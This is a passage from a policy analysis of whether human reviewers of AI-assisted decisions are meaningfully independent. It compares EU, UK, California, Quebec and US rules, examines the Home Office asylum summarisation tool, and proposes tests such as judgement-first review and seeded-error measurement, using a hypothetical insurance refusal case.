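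- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- correctly interpret the output, taking into account, for example, "the interpretation tools and methods available"
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- interrupt the system.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

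These duties do not apply yet to most of the decisions discussed here. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but the 2026 amendments postponed it to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. The list of high-risk uses includes public healthcare services and, in health insurance, risk assessment and pricing. A public insurer's system for refusing rehabilitation would therefore probably be high-risk, while a private insurer's might not be.

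An AI-written explanation could help satisfy Article 14. The paragraph in variant A could count as an interpretation tool, and the article doesn't require anyone other than the system's provider to produce it. An insurer could object that a misleading paragraph doesn't help the physician interpret the output *correctly*. But "correctly" might only mean that she understands what the output says, for example that a score of 0.8 is a probability and not a percentile. It doesn't clearly require her to know what produced the score.

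The EDPS is more sceptical about explanations, arguing that they can help people understand how a system generally works without revealing when it can't handle a case, which is when oversight matters most. A coherent explanation can also make a flawed system look legitimate. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short written cases. Their choices became significantly less accurate when they received wrong recommendations with easily understood explanations.

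A provider that helps overseers interpret the output could therefore make automation bias worse. Article 14 deals with the bias by requiring that people be able to remain aware of it, but awareness may not protect them much. In another study that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced accuracy at every level of experience, even though experienced radiologists presumably knew that software makes mistakes.

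The EDPS recommends practical changes, such as enough time for each review and working conditions in which people don't fear the consequences of an override, instead of relying on awareness. It also defines oversight as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. By that definition, an insurer that wanted to show its oversight was effective would need to know whether the physician's reviews led to better decisions, and couldn't just describe her training and explanation tool.

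Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

A second reviewer helps only if she can catch what the first one misses. If two physicians read only the paragraph in variant A, neither would learn about day seven. Two people checking a face match are better placed because each can compare the original photographs. Uber's two employees also had to agree, but the appeal court still wasn't convinced that their review was real.

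### California's definition

California's privacy regulations contain the shortest definition of human involvement. They cover technology that replaces human decisions or substantially replaces them, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, the reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
2. review and analyse the output, and "any other information that is relevant to make or change the decision"
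3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply. A business whose reviewers don't meet the definition must generally notify people in advance, explain how the technology works and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Significant decisions include those about healthcare services, jobs, housing and loans, but the final list leaves out insurance. California's definition would therefore probably not apply to the stroke patient's refusal, though other legislatures could copy it.

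The second requirement is more demanding than the UK draft's fifth criterion. It covers any information relevant to *changing* the decision, including the day-seven note. The reviewer also has to analyse the information, so a link the reviewer never opens would not meet the requirement.

The regulations don't make clear whether the reviewer must analyse all the relevant information that exists or only what the business gives her. If only the latter counts, a business could meet the requirement more easily by giving her less. The physician in variant A would pass because she had analysed everything she was given, while a physician with the full record would fail if she skipped a page. That would be perverse, so the broader reading seems better, at least for information the business already holds.

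### The five tests compared

| Test | Authority | Competence | Other information | Time | Source of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on Article 22 | Required | Required | All relevant data | Not specified | Not addressed |
| ICO's earlier AI guidance | Required | Required | All input data and additional factors | Not specified | Any explanation tool should be reliable |
| ICO's 2026 draft | Required | Required, with training | Data on which the decision was based | Review must come before the decision takes effect | Not addressed |
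| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Required, with training | Not required | Not specified | Interpretation tools can help; their author doesn't matter |
| California | Required | Must know how to interpret and use the output | Any other relevant information | Not specified | Not addressed |

All five tests require authority and some form of competence, which the physician has in every variant. None sets a minimum length for a review. The ICO's draft covers when the review happens, but a physician who spends thirty seconds on a file just before the refusal goes out has still reviewed it in time. A court might decide that she can't have analysed much in thirty seconds, but it would have to infer this from a general word such as "meaningful".

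None of the tests forbids a reviewer from learning about a case through an AI-written explanation. Only the ICO's earlier guidance treats the quality of the explanation as a factor in whether a decision is automated. A reviewer who relies on a bad explanation can still fail the other tests, but only indirectly, because she will have missed some relevant information.

In variant A, the insurer would have a weak case under the EU guidelines, since the physician has seen only the patient data that the AI mentioned. Its case would be weaker still under the ICO's earlier guidance, because she has no additional information and no reliable way to interpret the output. The outcome under the ICO's 2026 draft is less certain. The insurer could claim that she learned about the data behind the recommendation by reading the paragraph, but reading a description of a therapist's note is not obviously the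 same as taking the note into account.

The AI Act might not prevent the refusal. The insurer's system could include an interpretation tool, a warning about automation bias and a button to override the recommendation. The physician could have all the training the Act requires and still approve the refusal, because Article 14 does not give her a right to see the day-seven note.

In variant B, the outcome depends much more on what the physician does. If she doesn't open the links, she is like the hiring manager who only glanced at the red candidates, and the ICO would probably treat the refusal as automated. If she reads only the linked passages, she may satisfy the UK draft but not the EU guidelines or the better reading of California's definition, since she still hasn't considered the day-seven note. If she also reads the rest of the file, her review should count as meaningful under all these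 tests, unless the ICO still wants information that the AI never had.

The insurer would also need evidence of which of these things she did. After the Uber ruling, relying on a policy that tells physicians to open the links would be risky. A log of the documents she opened would help, and so would a note in her own words about why the patient could or couldn't manage the therapy. If the same language model drafted that note for her to sign, it would be little better as evidence than her signature alone.

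## Deciding from an AI summary of the record

An insurer worried about failing these tests could switch off the AI's recommendation and keep only its summary of the patient's file. The physician would then make the only decision, so nobody could accuse her of rubber-stamping the AI's recommendation. But if the summary included the day-three note and left out the day-seven note, she would probably still refuse the claim. She might even be more confident in the refusal, because no AI had told her what to decide.

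The UK's interior ministry, the Home Office, gives AI summaries to the officials who decide asylum claims, and courts in Quebec have set out when judges may use such summaries.

### How a summary can steer a decision

A summary can mislead the physician even if it includes both notes. If it ends with the patient's exhaustion on day three, she may remember mainly that. The therapist wrote that the patient stopped after fifteen minutes because he was exhausted. A summary could turn this into "unable to tolerate therapy", which makes one bad session sound like a lasting condition. Mistakes can also favour the patient. If the therapist wrote that the patient *might* manage three hours a day by the following week, a summary that dropped "might" would make him look like a stronger candidate than he was.

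The physician can catch distorted wording or false certainty by comparing a sentence in the summary with the note it came from. As in variant B, this check doesn't reveal omissions.

A summary may also make the reviewer less wary than a recommendation would. If she reads "refuse the claim", she knows what the AI recommends and can look for evidence against it. A summary without a stated conclusion gives her no obvious position to argue against.

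### The Home Office's pilot

British asylum officials must decide whether a person has a well-founded fear of persecution. The law requires them to look at all the material facts, according to the *Legal Opinion* commissioned by Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. Many of those facts come out in an interview, and the transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to condense the transcript.

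The Home Office tried the tool in two asylum offices in 2024 and reported the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Officials who had the summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32%. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions from each group and found similar quality. None of the 11 officials interviewed afterwards thought the summaries had influenced their decisions.

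The finding on quality is weaker than it looks. Specialists read every summary before the officials did and withdrew the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the officials used only summaries that had passed a check. The pilot was also small, with 334 logged cases in the group with the tool and 95 in the group without it. Even if the reviewers had assessed all of those decisions, a difference of ten percentage points in quality could have been due to chance. The officials' own impressions add little, because they could not report how a fact they never saw would have affected their decisions.

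### What failed after the rollout

The tool became available to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. It uses GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. The paper draws on ministers' letters, parliamentary answers and freedom of information requests. The group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but most of its figures come from the Home Office.

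By the end of July, Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 139 of these passed and 45 failed, a failure rate of 22%. The other 19 presumably received a verdict in between, because summaries can also be flagged for a second review without failing. Specialists gave 56 summaries a second review and failed 30 of them, according to Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. If only those 30 are counted as failures, the failure rate for the whole sample is 15%.

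Open Rights Group compares these rates with the pilot's 9% and concludes that the tool is doing worse. That may be true, but the pilot and the later checks used different standards. In the pilot, specialists withdrew a summary if it was inaccurate or missing information. In the later checks, a summary failed if specialists judged it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scored it 2 or lower for factual consistency. Illingworth points out that the marking form also includes a relevance score, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but that a low relevance score can't make a summary fail.

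An asylum summary that left out something as important as the day-seven note could therefore pass. A specialist might judge the summary useless because of a serious omission, but a clear and accurate account of most of the interview would still help an official become familiar with the case. The 22% may understate how many summaries leave out something important, and it may overstate how many contain factual errors, since some could have failed only for being unhelpful.

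Open Rights Group also objects that the Home Office checked just 0.3% of summaries. That figure rests on an estimate of 70,000 cases, because the Home Office hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. A sample of 203 summaries is reasonable for measuring the failure rate. If specialists chose them at random, the true rate is probably between 17% and 28%. The small share still matters, because nearly every official was working from a summary no specialist had checked.

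Officials don't seem to be catching many of the bad summaries. They can report problems to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Illingworth cautions that people under-report through any voluntary channel, so the number is a poor guide to the quality of the summaries. But such a low number is still a reason not to rely on officials to notice or report bad ones.

### Whether officials still read the transcript

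The government's main defence is that the summary doesn't replace the record. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, told Parliament in April that officials can't use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first, according to Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). He added that routine quality checks cover whether the official considered every document submitted in support of the claim. A Home Office spokesperson later said the tools help officials with "navigating interview records and policy information" and that the department would publish updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

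A bad summary is much less dangerous if every official reads the whole transcript. Illingworth argues that the time saving shows not every official does. The 23 minutes saved came from the time spent reviewing the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that officials read the summary instead of the record.

The pilot's figures imply that officials spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without the AI summary tool and 49 minutes with it. Even for a 50-page transcript, 49 minutes allows about a minute a page. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster, and officials told the evaluators that the summary worked as a refresher. Still, they spent about a third less time on the record, and the evaluation doesn't show which parts got less attention.

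Many officials have a source besides the AI summary, because they conducted the interview themselves. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports a 2025 survey by the borders inspectorate in which 73% of respondents said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, where the official who interviews the claimant normally also decides the claim. The official's memory of the interview provides grounds for the decision that did not come from the AI. But that memory fades if the decision takes months, and the official may have left by then, as about 42% of decision-makers were leaving each year, typically after 11 months in the job.

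The survey also suggests that officials have strong reasons to cut corners. About 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, and 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. In routine checks, 54% of decisions were of satisfactory quality, although reviewers thought 6% had the wrong outcome. The summarisation tool can't have caused this, since only six of the 252 officials had used it by then. But an official who is behind on her targets and has a summary will be tempted to skim the transcript.

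Even reading every page of the transcript wouldn't reveal facts that never came up in the interview. Inspectors found that some interviewers had asked claimants to limit their responses and had not properly explored important facts.

The claimant is often best placed to notice an omission. Claimants may correct the record of their interview, but Illingworth reports that they never see the summary. Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris, confirmed in August that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants it has used AI. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend the tool and commission an independent audit. The borders inspectorate, which is planning next year's inspections, has asked the group for more information.

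The tool has not visibly sped up the asylum system. According to Electronic Immigration Network, average monthly decisions since April were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Staffing and many other things also affect those numbers, so they don't show that the summaries failed to save time on individual cases.

### What Canadian courts allow

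A rule against delegating decisions doesn't settle whether a judge may read only a summary of the evidence, because she still decides the case herself. Non-delegation is the subject of the preamble to Felsky and Eltis's *Guidelines for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Canadian Courts* (2024), published by the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees federally appointed judges. In a survey for Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, eleven courts said the Council's principles shape how their judges use the technology. Mach's *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (2026) reports that the Council released an updated version in October 2026 to help judges deal with AI tools and deepfakes. A week after the update, Salyzyn's *Summarize This?* (2026), a column on judges and AI summaries, started from the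 new version and a set of guidelines from Quebec.

The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advises judges not to use generative AI to assess evidence or credibility, but allows a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony or a document. The guidelines are recommendations. The chief judges of Quebec's courts signed them on August 31, 2026, and the courts made them public in early September.

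In descriptive selection, the tool reproduces what someone said or wrote, and in what order, so that the judge can verify it at the source. Only the judge may make normative selections, which involve deciding what is relevant, decisive or credible.

This distinction is useful, but no short summary can fully keep to it. A tool that reduces 50 pages to two has to leave out nearly all of the text, and choosing what to keep requires some judgment about what matters. A list of every topic in the transcript, in order and with page numbers, is close to purely descriptive. So is a chronology of facts the judge has already identified, which the guidelines also allow. A summary of the basis of an asylum claim is much less descriptive. The Home Office's relevance score is based on the assumption that the tool will try to pick out the most important facts, which in Quebec would be the judge's job.

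The guidelines partly make up for this by requiring the judge to independently verify all AI-generated content against her notes, the recording, the transcript or the source document. According to the guidelines, this checking can cancel out the time saved. The guidelines also instruct judges not to give AI tools their notes on current cases or any identifiable data, so for now a judge could seldom use AI to summarise live testimony. One lawyer complains in Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026) that the courts list prohibitions without showing judges how to use the technology properly.

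Verification catches invented material better than omissions, since anyone can expose a fake case by looking it up. In March, the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited cases that did not exist, and the report added to the courts' sense of urgency, according to CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026).

An optional checklist attached to the guidelines does more to address omissions. It covers whether the judge formed her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it. This applies judgement-first review to a summary instead of a recommendation.

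### "The one who decides must hear"

American courts faced the same problem long before AI. In the 1930s the US Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for the agencies that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies complained that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and had relied on his staff. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court ruled that if this was true, they had not received the "full hearing" the law required. The Court wrote that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that an officer who decides on the evidence must consider and appraise it himself.

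The Court did not expect him to read every page. An examiner could take the evidence, and "competent subordinates" could sift and analyse it.

The Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record, which ran to thousands of pages, and had read the agencies' briefs. When the case returned to the Court in 1938, the Court struck down his order for a different reason. Officials who had argued the government's side had prepared findings and discussed them with him privately, and the agencies had no fair chance to answer the government's claims. When the case came back again in 1941, the Court held that he should never have had to testify about how he reached his decision.

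The Morgan rule is strict but hard to enforce, because someone who suspects an official read only the summary can't normally question her about it. The rule also comes from US law on formal hearings, so it doesn't bind the Home Office, Quebec's judges or a private insurer.

California has a similar requirement for insurers. SB 1120, passed in 2024, bars AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another competent professional must make that decision by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

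The stroke patient would have a good argument under this law if his insurer's physician had read only an AI summary. She had to consider his history, and a summary without the day-seven note is incomplete. But while SB 1120 is clear about who must decide and what she must consider, it doesn't expressly require her to read the original notes. The insurer could reply that doctors consider patients' histories by reading summaries every day, such as the discharge letters hospitals send to family doctors. It could also say that its software complied with the ban on AI refusals, since it only summarised the file.

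### Is an AI summary like a subordinate's?

The best argument for the insurer and the Home Office comes from the Morgan allowance. If a subordinate may sift the evidence, perhaps software may too. Software is better in some respects, because fatigue doesn't affect it during a long record and its owner can test it on a thousand transcripts before anyone relies on it.

The Court made its allowance for competent subordinates, though, and a tool can be testable without being competent. A tool that fails more than one in five checks under the Home Office's own standard is not obviously competent. Comparing it with the notes officials write for themselves would be fairer, but the Home Office's pilot did not score those notes in the same way.

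An official can also ask a human assistant whether the claimant mentioned his brother, or why a date is missing. A chatbot with access to the transcript could answer such questions, but the official would have to know what to ask, and the answer would come from the system she was trying to check.

Scale is a bigger difference. An assistant who tends to overlook signs of improvement affects only the files she summarises, and her colleagues may notice that her summaries differ from theirs. If a single tool used nationwide has the same flaw, it affects every file, and there may be no other summaries to compare. The errors could also be concentrated in particular groups. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) raises this concern about claimants whose first language isn't English. The Home Office's pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality,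 but it was too small to test every group.

The 1938 decision suggests that secrecy matters more than whether a person or a machine wrote the summary. The livestock agencies could not answer findings that officials had discussed privately with the Secretary. An asylum claimant likewise can't answer a summary she doesn't know exists, and it would be just as objectionable if a human assistant had written it. Relying on a summary, as judges do with their clerks, is acceptable largely because the people affected have other ways to show the decision-maker facts the summary left out.

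### Available, linked or read

Reviewers' access to the record varies widely, and an organisation may claim they have it when they can merely open the record. An asylum official can open the transcript, but the pilot version of the summary tool did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some officials told the evaluators that they saved little time because the references were missing. Fewer than half of those surveyed thought the summary gave them the right amount of information, and 23% of users were not fully confident in it.

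Linking each statement to its source is a clear improvement. Users of the Home Office's second AI tool, which searches the department's policy notes on asylum seekers' home countries, reported getting sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. Links make checking easy, but as in variant B, they lead only to passages the AI used.

A better tool would also list the parts of the transcript that its summary leaves out, for example "pages 31 to 36, questions about the family's shop". The official still wouldn't know what the claimant said there, but she would know there was something to read. The list would have to come from the transcript's page and question numbers, since a model that omitted a topic from its summary might also omit it from the list.

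When a law requires someone to consider the evidence, she ought to read at least the evidence on the question that decides the case, rather than merely have access to it. The Morgan rule allows her to get help with the rest. The physician could skip the patient's old dental records, but she should read everything his therapists wrote about his stamina. To find those notes without depending on the AI's selection, she needs to search the file herself or read all of it.

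The timing of the summary also matters. The Home Office wants it to orient officials, so it is most useful before they read the transcript, but that is also when it can most easily shape what they look for. An official who interviewed the claimant could write a few lines about the basis of the claim before opening the summary. This would take a few minutes, but she could then use the summary to jog her memory and notice where it differed from her own account.

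If the file is too long for anyone to read, the best substitute may be to show the summary to the person it describes. The stroke patient's hospital could have pointed out the missing note in one sentence. Asylum claimants may need a lawyer or an interpreter to do the same, and some would dispute fair summaries, so these checks would take up some of the time the tool saves.

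## Tests a regulator could use for independence

Showing a summary to the patient helps only if he notices what is missing. A regulator may also want a minimum standard for the insurer's own review, and its inspectors would need a way to tell whether an insurer met it. Words such as "meaningful" and "effective" give them little to check. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that only look like human control. It calls for explicit tests of whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence and authority to judge independently.

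*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways of checking human oversight. An inspector can work through a checklist, with items such as whether the system has a stop button and whether reviewers have had training. This is cheap, but an organisation can pass every item and still have ineffective reviewers. Alternatively, researchers can test whether reviewers notice and correct bad outputs. This gives much better evidence, but it takes money and expertise, and the results may not apply to a different workplace.

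Six candidate tests range from a simple checklist item to a full experiment:

1. Disclosure: the reviewer knows that an AI wrote the explanation.
2. Source access: she can trace every claim in the explanation to the record.
3. Judgement-first review: she records a view before she sees the AI's.
4. Own reasons: she justifies the outcome without citing the AI.
5. Separate provenance: the explanation and the recommendation come from different sources.
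6. Measured performance: she catches enough seeded errors, and her override rate makes sense given how often the AI is wrong.

### Disclosure

Disclosure takes almost no effort. The insurer adds a label above the paragraph, and an inspector checks the screen for it. The label might make the physician a little more wary, but it gives her no new facts about the patient and no extra time. It does not secure independence in any of the four senses. All four variants of the stroke case could pass this test, even variant A.

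Even this test can be hard to enforce. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that nobody can reliably tell AI-written text from human writing after the fact. Widely used detectors flagged more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. An inspector can more easily check the logs of the insurer's own software than judge the text. But if a nurse pastes an AI summary into her notes, the label disappears and the physician will probably mistake the summary for the nurse's work.

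Disclosure is still worth requiring because some of the other tests depend on knowing which text came from an AI, but it shouldn't count as evidence of independence.

### Source access

To check source access, an inspector could pick fifty explanations at random, follow every link and see whether each linked passage supports the claim. The software's logs would also show how often physicians open the links. Most of the cost comes from building the links and from the time physicians spend reading the passages.

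*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who decides how long to spend looking for errors in an AI's draft. In the model, when errors become quicker to find, it becomes worthwhile to look for rarer ones, so fewer get through.

This assumes the reviewer can find the error by looking, but links don't show what was left out. Source access therefore gives the physician in variant B only part of the evidential independence she needs. Variants A and D fail the test, and variant C passes because the physician there has the whole record.

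Better presentation may also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026) tested ways of showing people what an AI agent had done. With a new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. These studies did not involve reviewing insurance claims, but an insurer that installed well-designed links could easily get the same result.

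The easiest way for an insurer to formally pass the test is to supply links that nobody opens. A stricter version would require the insurer to give the physician the full record and to log which parts she reads.

### Judgement-first review

The document evaluation tool *DOCUEVAL* hides the AI's results until the reviewer has finished their own evaluation, which shows that judgement-first review is technically simple. It highlights where the two evaluations differ, lets the reviewer flag faulty AI reasoning, and logs the reviewer's actions. Its demonstration was a simulated review of a single research paper, so there is no evidence yet that it helps people catch more errors.

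Ghanem has published a table of conditions for effective review, with an indicator for each. For judgement-first review, the indicators are the share of decisions with a view recorded before the AI's verdict appeared, and how often that view differed from the verdict. An inspector could also check timestamps, since a physician who records "refuse" six seconds after opening a forty-page file has formally met the rule but can't have read the file.

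This test ensures procedural independence if the reviewer also has enough time and the authority to disagree with the AI. It ensures evidential independence only if she forms her view from the record and not from an AI summary, so a regulator should state that requirement in the rule. Only variant C passes the test.

It also takes a lot of physician time. If reading a file takes twenty minutes, a thousand refusals take about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one physician. An insurer that bought AI to save this time would save little of it.

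Arizona's law requires a medical director to review refusals, not approvals. If she receives only the files the AI proposes to refuse, she knows its recommendation before she opens one, and hiding it on the screen achieves very little. To conceal it, the insurer would have to mix in files the AI recommends approving, which means still more reading. But these files would also show whether she refuses claims she should accept.

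### Own reasons

A physician who has judged a case for herself should be able to explain the outcome without mentioning the AI. "The system found poor stamina" would fail this test, while "he stopped after fifteen minutes of therapy on day three" would pass. Writing a few sentences of explanation takes much less time than reading every file from the beginning.

The basic version is too easy to pass. In variant A the physician could write that the patient tolerates only short sessions and so couldn't manage several hours of therapy a day. She hasn't cited the AI, and the reasoning is sound, but every fact about the patient came from the AI's paragraph. A language model could also write the sentence for her. Variant D has the same weakness.

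A regulator could improve the test by requiring the physician to cite the record and to give the best evidence against her decision. To meet the second requirement in the stroke case, she would have to look for signs that the patient was improving. In variant A she has nowhere to look. In variant B she can cite the day-three note, but she will find the day-seven note only if she searches beyond the links. In variant C she has already read both notes.

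An inspector could count how often a physician's reasons include a relevant fact that the AI left out. The inspector could also choose some recent refusals and ask the physician to explain them with the file open and the AI's explanation hidden.

The test only partly secures evidential independence. If the reviewer writes her reasons after seeing the AI's, she may be justifying a conclusion she reached by following the AI. Her explanation would then be plausible but not faithful to how she reached the conclusion, a problem that AI explanations can also have.

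The rule should cover approvals of the AI's recommendations as well as overrides. In its AI guidance page *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. Some US agencies go further and require a supervisor to approve overrides. Such records are useful, but busy reviewers will probably agree with the AI more often if disagreeing means paperwork and agreeing takes one click.

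### Separate provenance

A regulator could forbid the system that recommends a refusal from also explaining it. An inspector would look at the contracts, find out which models the insurer uses and check what information the explaining model receives. The insurer would have to pay for another model and probably share patients' health records with another company.

Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share, including a common ancestor model and the software tools around them. Hiring another company might change only one or two of these. Any measurement of how much the two models' errors overlap would also go out of date when either company updated its model.

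The variants show that this test measures the wrong thing. Variant D passes even if the second model saw only the refusal and the stated reason. Variant C fails if the AI's view and its explanation come from the same supplier, even though the physician has read the whole record before seeing either. At best, separate provenance makes the two AI systems' errors partly independent. It could be a useful extra safeguard if the second model had to assess the full record without seeing the recommendation, but it does not show that the physician exercised any judgement.

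### Measured performance

The last test measures whether reviewers catch mistakes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for companies that let AI agents do much of their research. Humans at these companies might still make some decisions, such as whether to release a model. To find out whether they use their own judgement, a company would plant flawed proposals among the AI's real ones and report what share the humans overrode.

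Two US practices offer precedents for testing reviewers with cases whose correct answers are already known. The Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results the regulator knows but they don't, and can face sanctions. The ICO likewise suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information, but as an option and not an expectation.

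An insurer could take closed cases with known answers, change the identifying details and add them to the physicians' queue with wrong recommendations. Someone would have to intercept the decisions so that no real patient was affected. The test also needs correct recommendations, because a physician who overrides everything will catch every wrong one.

The results depend heavily on which errors are seeded. A refusal that names the wrong patient is easy to catch from the paragraph alone, so the physician in variant A might do well if all the seeded errors were like that. If the paragraph leaves out a decisive note, she can't do better than chance. Ghanem recommends reporting results separately for each kind of fault. In insurance, these could include omissions, misquotations and misread coverage rules.

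Ghanem also suggests comparing how often a reviewer misses the AI's own errors with how often she misses errors from another source. Suppose a physician misses 20% of the seeded errors. Independent doctors then recheck a random sample of real refusals and find that she missed 60% of the AI's actual mistakes, a ratio of three. Either the seeded errors were too easy or she tends to miss the same things the AI does, and in both cases her 80% detection rate on the seeded errors is misleading.

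Pistillo and colleagues warn that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so even a fairly run test probably overstates how many errors reviewers catch in ordinary work. Continuous testing would help, since a physician who never knows which files contain planted errors has a reason to check them all. An insurer could also make the test too easy by planting obvious errors, or staff could learn to recognise old ones. The regulator should therefore choose the test cases, keep them secret and replace them regularly.

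The test needs a fairly large number of seeded errors. If a physician catches 12 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range is about 50% to 70%. With one seeded file in every 50, she would have to review 5,000 files to encounter 100 seeded ones. An insurer could get an answer sooner by pooling its physicians' results, but a good average might then hide a physician who approves everything.

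### Why an override rate alone misleads

It would take much less work to compare how often physicians override the AI with how often the AI is wrong. Ghanem includes this comparison among the indicators. But override rates, like approval rates, can be the same for physicians with very different abilities.

Suppose again that an AI recommends 1,000 refusals and 100 of them are wrong. Three physicians each review all of them.

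| Physician | Override rate | Wrong refusals caught | Sound refusals overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides one file in ten at random | 10% | 10 | 90 | 180 |
| Overrides exactly the wrong refusals | 10% | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides only when certain | 4% | 40 | 0 | 60 |

The first physician's override rate equals the AI's error rate, but her reviews increase the total number of errors. The third looks too deferential by comparison but is far more useful. A target for overrides would favor the first physician over the third, and physicians could meet it by overturning a few refusals each week, whether or not those refusals were wrong.

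A very low override rate can prove that a review is failing, because a physician can't catch more errors than she makes overrides. If 100 of 1,000 refusals are mistaken and she overrides only 5, she has caught at most 5 of the mistakes. A high override rate, however, can't prove that the review is working. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes a similar point about high correction rates and recommends combining such figures with a qualitative review of individual cases.

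The comparison also requires an honest, current estimate of the AI's error rate, which means rechecking a random sample of its recommendations. If reviewers think the rate is lower than it is, they may check less. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked one-page briefs that another AI had drafted. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. This doesn't show how physicians would react, but an insurer should be careful about advertising its AI's accuracy to reviewers.

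### How the tests compare

The table gives a verdict on each test and shows how the four variants would do.

| Test | Independence it secures | Cost | How to pass on paper only | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | None | Very low | Label everything | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Source access | Evidential, in part | Low to moderate | Supply links nobody opens | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
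| Judgement-first review | Procedural, and evidential if she reads the record | High | Record a view without reading | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Own reasons | Evidential, in part | Moderate | Reword the AI's paragraph | Pass on paper only | Pass if she opens the links | Pass | Pass on paper only |
| Separate provenance | Error, in part | Moderate | Hire a second supplier but show its model only the refusal | Fail | Fail | Fail if the supplier is the same | Pass |
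| Measured performance | Error | Moderate to high | Seed easy errors | Fail on omissions | Probably fail on omissions | Likely pass | Depends on what the second model saw |

Judgement-first review and measured performance work best together. Judgement-first review ensures that the physician has the facts before the AI can influence her, and measuring her performance shows whether she uses them. Written reasons would help an inspector understand why she missed something.

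Passing all six tests would not make the physician institutionally independent, because she could still work for an insurer that saves money when she refuses a claim. The ICO expects human reviewers to be independent and their reporting lines to reflect this. An inspector could also check whether physicians' pay or targets depend on how many claims they refuse, but a patient who wants a reviewer with no stake in the outcome needs someone outside the insurer.

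### Green's objection

All six tests assume that human review is worth improving. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that relying on it can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and found that most research suggested people could not do what the policies expected. As a result, the policies made faulty algorithms look safe enough to use.

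Green sees a basic mismatch in asking people to check a system that an organisation adopted because it predicts better than people do. He cites evidence that when people override algorithms, they do so harmfully more often than helpfully. He thinks an agency should improve or stop using a system that is so unreliable that it needs frequent overrides.

Oversight also tends to shift blame onto junior staff. After a facial recognition system led police in Detroit to arrest an innocent Black man, the police chief and the companies behind the technology blamed the human investigators. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use the system were more responsible than the detective who followed it.

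He proposes a two-stage process that agencies would have to complete before using an algorithm. First, the agency writes a report explaining why the algorithm is suitable for this kind of decision and reliable enough for the stakes. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must also run experiments, first with lay people and then with the professionals who would use it, to show that they can oversee it. Second, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the algorithm without their approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council decides.

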